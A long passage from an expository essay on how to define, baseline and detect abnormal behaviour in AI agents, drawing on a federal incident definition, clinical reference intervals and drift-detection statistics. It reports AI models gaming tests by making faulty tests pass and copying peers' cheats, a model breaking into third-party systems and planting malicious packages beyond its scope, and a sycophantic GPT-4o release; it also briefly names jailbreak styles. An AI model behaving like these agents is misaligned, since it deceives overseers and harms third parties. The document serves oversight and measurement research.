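In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a definition that avoids most of these difficulties. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, their voluntary guide for organizations that train or test advanced agents, defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

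This definition does not depend on what the agent believed. A reviewer with the prompts and the record of actions would probably have classified the PyPI upload as a control incident in July, and would have had no reason to change that classification in September. This stability is very useful for counting incidents and comparing the counts. The drawback is that an honest mistake and a reckless act count the same.

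Judgment is still needed, though in fewer places. The agencies set no threshold for "significant". They also include "explicit or implicit" policies, and the Mythos 5 case depends on the word "implicit". Anthropic's prompts had described the exercise as cut off from the internet without stating which systems were in scope, so the model broke no written rule about its targets, only one that almost any operator would take for granted. Two reviewers would probably agree about that case but might well disagree about a library upgrade. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an occurrence that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident, which leaves even more room for argument.

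The definition also omits behavior that other people would call abnormal. If someone deliberately built a backdoor into a model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and not as the primary cause of a control incident. But the safeguards in Section 103 of the Senate bill could easily cover backdoors. People using the two federal texts would then get different counts from the same records. Neither count would be wrong, as long as it was published with the definition used.

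Anthropic itself made such a count in a simulated version of the exercise, recording how many of 150 runs contained at least one act such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33 percent. Comparing them did not require settling what either model believed. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high because its automated tester was trying to provoke such acts, but the 49-point gap is still hard to dismiss.

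### Gödel and the unfinished list

An operator can't write down everything an agent must not do, which is presumably why the agencies included implicit policies. According to the logical argument, this is difficult in principle as well as in practice. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extended this theorem to the rules that keep AI systems within bounds. Vassilev works at NIST, which publicized his proof in June 2026, after it appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

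The proof begins with a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. A "checker" is anything that enforces the policy, and Vassilev names anomaly detection as an example. The checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could make it longer by adding a harmless remark about the weather and telling the system to ignore it.

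Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose that a checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt. The program needs a fixed amount of code, c, plus enough bits to write down the number n. Writing down one million takes only 20 bits, so for a large enough n

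c + log₂ n < n

The program is then shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy or, as he puts it in NIST's announcement, that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial ...". The theorem doesn't by itself establish this. The checker can't verify a fact about the shortest program that prints x, but a filter can block x without knowing that fact. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" also has infinitely many forbidden prompts, and a simple text search enforces it perfectly. For policies about what a prompt means, Vassilev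 has better evidence in the attacks he lists. Attackers have hidden requests in poetry, in role play and in pictures drawn with keyboard characters. These attacks are enough to support his practical advice to keep looking for such prompts and keep updating the guardrails, which doesn't depend on an argument from Gödel.

Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it is about whether an evading prompt exists, not how often an agent goes out of bounds on 200 named tasks. People could measure that rate by reading every record, just as a bearing factory can measure the share of its bearings that crack, even though it can't promise that none ever will. Vassilev's argument does show that a measured rate of zero is not a guarantee, but so do ordinary statistics. An agent that goes out of bounds in 1 percent of tasks will get through 200 of them without a lapse about 13 percent of the time.

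An unfinished list also limits measurement, because a rate covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within its scope, and it expects other gaps remain. Searching for known incidents has the same weakness. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three break-ins but missed a set of records that contained a fourth, from January.

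Rates are also of limited use against an attacker, who keeps trying tasks until one works and then reuses it, rather than drawing tasks at random. Vassilev suggests aiming instead to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Cost is a quantity, and testing laboratories already measure something similar when they rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attacker with specified tools. A laboratory could likewise report how many hours a team of stated skill needed to get past a model's guardrails. The result would be a method-defined measurand, like Rockwell hardness, but it would go out of date quickly, since a developer who took Vassilev's advice would change the guardrails each time the team succeeded.

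## Choosing the baseline that abnormal behavior departs from

The baseline for the coding agent's 2.5 percent rate could be an earlier version of the same agent, a population of comparable agents, or a document stating how the agent should behave. A tester who uses only one of these will miss some faults that another would reveal.

Many organizations seem to have no baseline at all. NIST's testing center, then called CAISI, heard this when it asked people how they monitor AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers that the center's staff collected. One of the first two workshops had 33 federal specialists and the other had 26 outside experts, while 157 people attended the last. Reviewers sorted the material from the workshops and papers by theme.

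One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", or limits on how far a system could move from its baseline before someone had to act. They lacked good ground truth, meaning examples labeled with established correct answers. One of the papers described such labels for systems in use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Another participant did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

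Rao and colleagues worked from notes of anonymous remarks, so they can't say what share of organizations lacks a baseline, and they don't propose a baseline of their own. The gaps they found are connected, because a threshold is a distance from a baseline, and nobody can tell whether the baseline is sound without ground truth. Clinical laboratories have dealt with the same problems for decades.

### How a blood test gets its normal range

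Before the 1960s, each hospital laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of patients, so a patient who moved to another region could not compare new results with old ones. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) dates the beginning of the change to 1969, when Gräsbeck and Saris proposed taking the range from properly chosen healthy people. Clinical chemists now call it a reference interval, partly because patients took "normal" to mean healthy.

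To establish a reference interval, a laboratory recruits people who meet stated criteria for health, measures the substance in their blood, and takes the central 95 percent of the results. The standard guideline asks for at least 120 people, which some chemists think is too few. With 120 results, the interval leaves out the three lowest and the three highest. Because so few people determine each limit, the laboratory can also give a confidence interval for the limit.

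Five percent of healthy people fall outside the interval by construction. If a doctor orders several independent tests for a healthy patient, the chance that at least one result falls outside is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of tests. For ten tests this is 40 percent, and for 20 tests it is about 64 percent. Real tests often overlap, which usually makes the chance smaller, but a doctor who orders enough of them will eventually find something "wrong" with almost anyone.

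The same would happen with a standard that checked a model on 20 independent indicators, such as how often it deletes tests, invents results or contacts outside servers. Nearly two-thirds of ordinary models would get at least one flag. To reduce that to 5 percent, the committee would have to widen each interval to cover about 99.74 percent of ordinary models. Only 0.13 percent would then lie beyond each limit. A laboratory would have to test about 780 models to expect one beyond a given limit, so a sample of 120 could not show where the limits should be.

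The laboratory also has to decide who is healthy. Doctors use medical history, examinations and other tests, and still miss diseases that have not yet caused symptoms. Timbrell points out that the World Health Organization and the American Diabetes Association use different cut-offs for prediabetes. A committee choosing healthy models could exclude any known to have broken into a real company's systems, which would rule out Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it would miss models whose break-ins nobody had noticed. It also could not simply choose models with low rates of out-of-scope actions, because that choice would determine the limit it was trying to find.

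### A hundred and twenty models, and how many ancestors

A reference interval for models would flag an agent whose rate was far from those of comparable agents. An independent laboratory could collect much of the data itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 of them available through an API, and others have weights that anyone can download. The laboratory would have to pay for the runs and repeat them as new models replaced old ones.

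Finding 120 models is easy, since one public leaderboard alone has results for 349, but finding 120 independent ones is much harder because a few companies make many of them. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic released 49 of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count. In mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, not counting variants built on the same model. There must be more by now, but 19 of those 33 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and three of the 19 generate video. Many of the models in a sample drawn from these would be related, as if a laboratory had recruited its 120 healthy people from a dozen families.

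Models from different companies may also be related, because developers train them on much of the same public text and some train on the answers of a competitor's model, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If the agencies are right, a Chinese model could share a behavior with an American one because it was trained on the American model's answers.

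Researchers can test whether models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This complicates using leading models as a reference population, because they tend to share mistakes.

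Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into an effective number of independent models. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people, and used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine models were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, 120 models would be equivalent to 2.5, and the limit for any number of models is 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

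Results are similar on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates from 30 different small models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

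These figures describe how often models fail on the same question, so none of them is the effective size of a reference population for coding agents. A reference interval depends instead on how widely the models' overall rates are spread. For example, two agents could delete tests equally often but in different tasks. Some of Kohli's "errors" may also be defensible readings, because a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most.

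The correlations are better evidence about faults that all models share. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A tester who looked for disagreement with the other models would have found nothing unusual in any of those answers. Likewise, if every coding agent deleted an inconvenient test in about 10 percent of tasks, the reference interval would be centered near 10 percent and all of them would pass. A judge model might well make the same mistake as the models it was judging. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

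A committee could at least remove closely related models from its sample. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a method that compares the learned weights of two models. The method perfectly separated pairs built on the same trained model from pairs that only belonged to the same series. It was less reliable at telling models in the same series from unrelated ones, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It needs the weights, which many leading developers keep secret, so the committee would have to ask those developers which earlier models theirs were built on.

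### Comparing a model with its own past

If the baseline is an earlier version of the same model, nobody has to recruit a population or define health. A new version is abnormal if its rate differs from the old version's by more than an agreed amount. The contract described earlier used this baseline when it allowed a new coding agent to score at most one percentage point above its predecessor.

Clinical laboratories also make this comparison. Their computers can hold back a result that is too far from the patient's previous one, in case someone has mixed up or contaminated the samples. To decide whether a change is larger than ordinary variation would explain, Timbrell gives the reference change value:

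RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation from the measuring method and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages of the average. Z sets the confidence level, and the √2 is there because both results are uncertain. If CV_A is 3 percent and CV_I is 4 percent, then with Z = 1.96 the two results must differ by about 14 percent before the doctor should suspect a real change. Statistical tests for changes between model versions use the same reasoning.

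This comparison can't reveal a fault that was present from the start. If every version of an agent has deleted tests in 10 percent of its tasks, the difference between versions is zero. The comparison may also miss a slow decline. Under the contract, an agent could begin at 1 percent and get worse by 0.9 points with each release without breaking the limit. After ten releases it would be at 10 percent. The buyer could detect this decline by comparing every release with one fixed version, if someone kept that version running.

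If the baseline is a model's previous version, usually only the developer can keep testing it. Once the developer withdraws that version, a customer has only the recorded results, which are of limited use if the customer later adds tasks to the test or replaces the judge model. A new company's first model has no previous version, and when a company trains a new model from scratch, it is debatable whether the previous one is an earlier version or just an older product.

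### Comparing a model with a document

A written specification can expose faults that every version of a model and all its competitors share. If the specification forbids deleting tests, an agent that deletes them departs from its baseline even if all other agents do the same. The committee still has to choose how much departure from the specification to tolerate.

The medical counterpart is the clinical decision limit, a cut-off that researchers derive from patients' outcomes. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, has both kinds of limit. In Timbrell's figures, its reference interval runs from 20 to 42 millimoles per mole, but the risk of diabetes is raised between 40 and 46, so a patient at 41 is inside the reference interval and at increased risk. The two ranges overlap because many apparently healthy people have slightly high blood sugar, and a reference interval taken from the population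 includes them.

Specifications for AI models don't have this kind of evidence behind them. Developers write them to describe the behavior they want, and no one has shown that a model that breaks a given rule in 3 percent of cases causes more accidents than one that breaks it in 1 percent. Specifications also have gaps. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, as "a living document" that changes as the company finds "new cases that require specification". Until someone notices such a case, as with the unrequested library upgrade, a tester has no rule to apply. After someone adds a rule, the same action may become abnormal, so a result needs to include the versions of both the document and the model.

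Someone also has to turn the document into tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) divided developers' specifications into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the answers of 16 models from six developers. In an earlier version (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's specification. These scores don't show which model behaved better, because each model was tested against its own developer's rules.

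Ahmed et al. found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent among the specification, the model's answers and the verdicts of a judge model from the same developer. The model may have broken a clear rule, the judge may have misapplied it, or the rule may have been vague. To find out which, people would have to read and classify a sample of the answers. Their classifications would provide the ground truth that participants in NIST's workshops said they lacked.

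An outsider can write the tests for a specification that the developer supplies. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that outsiders can question the models or read the developers' evaluations and incident reports, although it finds significant gaps in this evidence. A hospital or bank could also write its own, stricter specification, and would then have to produce its own test cases.

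### The same agent, alone and in company

A baseline also depends on the measurement conditions. Timbrell mentions that clenching a fist while giving blood can raise the potassium reading, and that pregnancy lowers hemoglobin. Laboratories can standardize how they take blood, and for some substances they have separate reference intervals for pregnant patients. The presence of other agents can affect an AI agent's behavior far more than a clenched fist affects a potassium reading.

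Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to satisfy particular test inputs, and told an agent that could not finish to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. A program flagged suspicious code, which was then checked by language models that were not told which condition the agent had been in.

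Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7 percent of cases when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with code labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labeled "accepted," 94 percent cheated. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the code of six neighbors over five rounds. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and labeled nothing as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This comparison alone can't prove that the neighbors caused the cheating, because Vaid didn't randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbors. The problem also mattered,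 since none of the agents cheated in 3,055 attempts in networks that worked on a second problem.

Experiments that changed the record directly are stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even without a cheat to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this.

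Suppose a laboratory measures a baseline cheating rate of 7 percent for agents working alone, and a customer then runs the same model in teams and sees 94 percent. The customer's result is abnormal by the laboratory's baseline but typical by one measured in teams. A written specification that prohibits cheating has the advantage of classifying every instance as a violation in both settings, although the rate still has to be measured in each.

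Setting a separate interval for each condition, as medicine does for different groups of patients, would be expensive, but less so than in medicine. Each new group of patients requires another 120 people, while a laboratory can run the same 120 models in every condition. Four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent works in a team and whether it sees others' grades, make 16 combinations, so the 120 models would need 1,920 sets of runs. The laboratory would still have to guess which conditions matter, and few people would have thought of testing the sentence about acceptance.

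Vaid's results also help in choosing between a population of models and an earlier version of the same model as the baseline. Clinical chemists sometimes make a similar choice using the index of individuality, which is the variation within one person, including the scatter of the method, divided by the variation between people. The population's reference interval works well when the index is above 1.4, but a doctor learns more from a patient's earlier results when it is below 0.6. When the models could see one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 96 percent of cases, gpt-4.1 in 86 percent, gpt-5.6-terra in 58 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 84. The standard deviation between these four models is about 43 percentage points, while chance would move a single model's rate by at most 6 points in samples of this size. This gives an index below 0.15, which favors comparing a model with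 its earlier version.

Four models are too few for a firm estimate, and the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But if models really differ this much, a reference interval would run from zero to nearly 100 percent. A new Claude Opus that cheated in 40 percent of cases would fall well inside that interval, and an evaluator could detect the problem only by comparing its behavior with its predecessor's or with the written rule.

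## Detecting that a model's behavior has changed

Researchers know how to use a model's own past better than any other baseline. They can ask the reference version and the current version the same questions, then test whether chance could explain the difference. Even so, Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, or change over time, among the open challenges of monitoring AI systems in use. People also use the word "drift" to mean several things.

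### Inputs, models and behavior

Suppose a company's coding agent took out-of-scope actions in 1 percent of its tasks in March and 2 percent in June. The programmers may have started giving it harder tasks, which is called input drift. In that case, the rate might still be 1 percent if the agent repeated March's tasks. Alternatively, the developer may have changed the model, or the software and chips that run it. The company cares about whether the agent's behavior has changed, meaning that it now responds differently to the same task.

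A change to a model or its software may not noticeably affect its behavior, and its behavior can change a great deal even when its weights stay the same. Three times in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered standing instructions, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

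A tester can rule out input drift by sending the same prompts every time, but a fixed set of prompts gradually stops resembling what customers ask for.

### The argument over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on fixed sets of prompts. Asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84 percent of the time in March and 51 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 50 to 76 percent. GPT-4 also stopped showing its work, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 percent.

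Many people took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model's behavior can change without any loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first round of training. Developers never repeat that round, but they regularly adjust the model's behavior with cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that neither version could tell prime numbers from composite ones, and that the two versions differed only in which answer they tended to guess.

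Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures of 84 and 51 percent come from this mixed set. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50 percent on it, so the March result seems to contradict the reply. The likely explanation is that the two groups tested different kinds of composites, in which case both results may well be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, so the last digit did not reveal that a number was composite. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could often recognize these easier composites.

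The dispute about code is easier to settle. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 52 percent of the March programs and 70 percent of the June programs passed their tests. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a company that fed its output straight into other software would have seen most of it fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change like this can hurt users as much as a real loss of capability.

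### Comparing two piles of answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester needs to know how often its answers differ when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Answers differed on 2.8 percent of the questions between two runs of the March version and on 7 percent between two runs of the June version, but on 27 percent between the March and June versions. A two-sample test formalizes this kind of comparison.

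Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for people who rent an open model, such as Meta's Llama, from a hosting company. The customer can download the original weights and produce reference answers, but sees only the text that the company's endpoint, the address that receives requests, sends back. In the main experiments, the tester chose 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each from both sources. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

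MMD = S_PP + S_QQ − 2 × S_PQ

S_PP is the average similarity between two reference answers, S_QQ is the average between two of the company's answers, and S_PQ is the average between a reference answer and a company answer. If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. If two reference answers match at 10 percent of positions on average, two company answers at 12 percent, and a reference answer and a company answer at 8 percent, the MMD is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.08, or 0.06.

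To find out whether 0.06 is more than chance would produce, the tester can use a permutation test. The tester mixes the two sets of answers to each prompt, deals them into two new piles at random, and calculates the MMD again. The new piles can differ only by chance, because each draws on both sources. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.008. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would conclude that the sources differ.

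Gao and colleagues first applied the test to models they had altered themselves. They quantized some, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money, and added a hidden statistical watermark to the text produced by others. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was.

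A large distance doesn't mean the answers are worse. On programming problems, where a computer could check the answers, the MMD accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints. The test also misses some differences because it compares each position separately. If one model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, and another answers "yes no" and "no yes" equally often, each word is equally common at each position, so the MMD can't distinguish the models.

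Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an audit of companies that might secretly substitute a cheaper model, found that the test's power on smaller models stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, which is no better than guessing at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The audit also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check for auditors who have the weights, which compares a company's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed.

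### Tests that need a single token

Some companies report the probabilities of the model's top candidates for each token. Chauvin and colleagues used these to build a much cheaper test. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the reported probabilities. They repeat this several times, then use a permutation test to compare each token's average with its earlier average. A single letter is enough because most changes to a model affect all of its weights. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

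Researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Of the four companies the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method works only where companies report token probabilities, which they did at 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

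Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this restriction by looking for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. At a very low temperature, even a slight change in either token's score greatly changes the odds between them. Suppose the temperature is 0.001 and a change to the model lowers one score by 0.01. The odds go from even to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so a reply that used to vary becomes practically fixed. Someone who sees only the replies can detect this after a few tries. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters.

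Comparing an endpoint with its own past works less well for relays, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. *KBF* (2026) excludes such methods from its comparison because relays often change their suppliers and settings. An auditor has to compare a relay with the official model instead. Researchers are still developing ways to do this, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) proposes another low-cost test.

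### From changed text to changed rates

Fifteen one-token replies can be enough to show that a model has changed, but they don't show whether a coding agent goes outside its instructions more often. For that, someone has to run the agent on real tasks and count. The number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To tell 1 percent from 2 percent, n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tasks per version. With only the 200 tasks of protocol P, the rate would have to rise from 1 percent to about 6 percent for the same chance of detection.

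A buyer with 200 tasks could write the one-point limit into the contract but couldn't reliably enforce it.

### Testing every day

If a company's model has not changed, each test has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. A company that tests every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and engineers who get used to ignoring them will probably ignore a real one too.

Factories have long handled this problem with control charts. In the simplest kind, an inspector plots each day's result and investigates only if it lies more than three standard deviations from the usual average. For normally distributed results, this happens by chance on about 0.27 percent of days, or about once a year. The wider limits make small changes harder to detect. Suppose the coding agent does 200 tasks a day and usually goes outside its instructions in five of them. The upper limit is then just under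 12 tasks. If the true average rises to eight, the daily count will exceed that limit on only about one day in nine.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is better at finding small, lasting changes because it remembers earlier days. The inspector keeps a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is today's count and k is 6.5, halfway between the usual average and the average that would cause concern. The total tends to fall back to zero at five tasks a day, but at eight it grows by about 1.5 a day and would pass an alarm level of 10 in about a week. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM charts as a possible improvement to their log-probability test, which used a limit of 12 standard deviations and a minimum size for the change. Such a strict limit is understandable, because the 5 percent level would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms in their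 nearly 43 endpoint-years of hourly data.

A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the testing goes on for years. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each day by a factor that is large when the evidence for a change is strong. When nothing has changed, the factor must average no more than 1, whatever happened on earlier days. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 without a change is then at most 5 percent. One permitted factor is 1/(2√p), where p is the day's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, so two such days in a row would take the score from 1 to 25.

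Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) use sequential evidence of this kind in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their system sends an endpoint 800 short requests at regular intervals, usually every few hours, and compares the replies with a baseline sample. When they changed the model, its software or the precision of its weights, the system detected the change at the next sample. A small change of temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 samples to detect because the evidence had to build up. One weakness is that the system always uses the same baseline sample, so an unusual baseline would distort every comparison.

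Some endpoints are never stable enough to have a useful baseline. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared companies that hosted the same model, Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, showed no changes, while almost every sample from DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm.

### Faults that the companies' own tests missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the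 update based on the evaluations and the user test. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was obvious, and the company began to restore the old version the next day.

A two-sample test would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew that it had changed the model. It also had a written baseline, since its Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but it had no launch test for that rule. The trial with users was a poor substitute. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes these ratings can favor agreeable answers. Users who rated flattery highly would probably prefer it in a trial too.

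Anthropic's problems later that year came from the systems that run its models. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September. One sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, another corrupted the output of several models, and the third was a compiler error that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's postmortem, the routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After the company changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. Willison (2025) quotes the postmortem, in which Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had failed to capture the degradation.

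Intermittent faults are very hard to detect from an average. Suppose the routing fault doubled the failure rate of the requests it affected, from 10 to 20 percent. If it affected 0.8 percent of requests, the overall failure rate would rise only from 10 to 10.08 percent, and a tester would need about 2.2 million trials per version to detect the change. If it affected 16 percent of requests, about 5,900 trials per version would be enough. Anthropic could have detected the fault more easily by comparing its servers with one another, if it knew which server had handled each request.

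In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly complained that it had become less intelligent. The company again found three causes. On March 4 it had lowered the default amount of reasoning because, as The Decoder reports, internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. On March 26 it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session. On April 16 it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words at the end. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from this instruction, but InfoQ (2026) reports that a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in quality.

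Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. An outsider monitoring the models would probably have found nothing either, because the changes were in the software around the model and the company says its API was not affected. A one-token test would be especially unlikely to reveal a fault that deletes earlier reasoning, since the fault appears only after several turns.

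### A change that may not be a fault

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about an endpoint run by a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but it doesn't show whether any customer got worse answers. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, because the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them were different.

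Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes could make research impossible to reproduce. They propose using their test as a cheap first check that prompts a closer investigation. For the coding agent, the investigation would mean running a few thousand tasks under protocol P and comparing the difference in rates with the agreed tolerance. It would also have to establish whether the change was for the worse, since a two-sided test can also flag an improvement, such as a fall in the rate from 2 percent to 1 percent.

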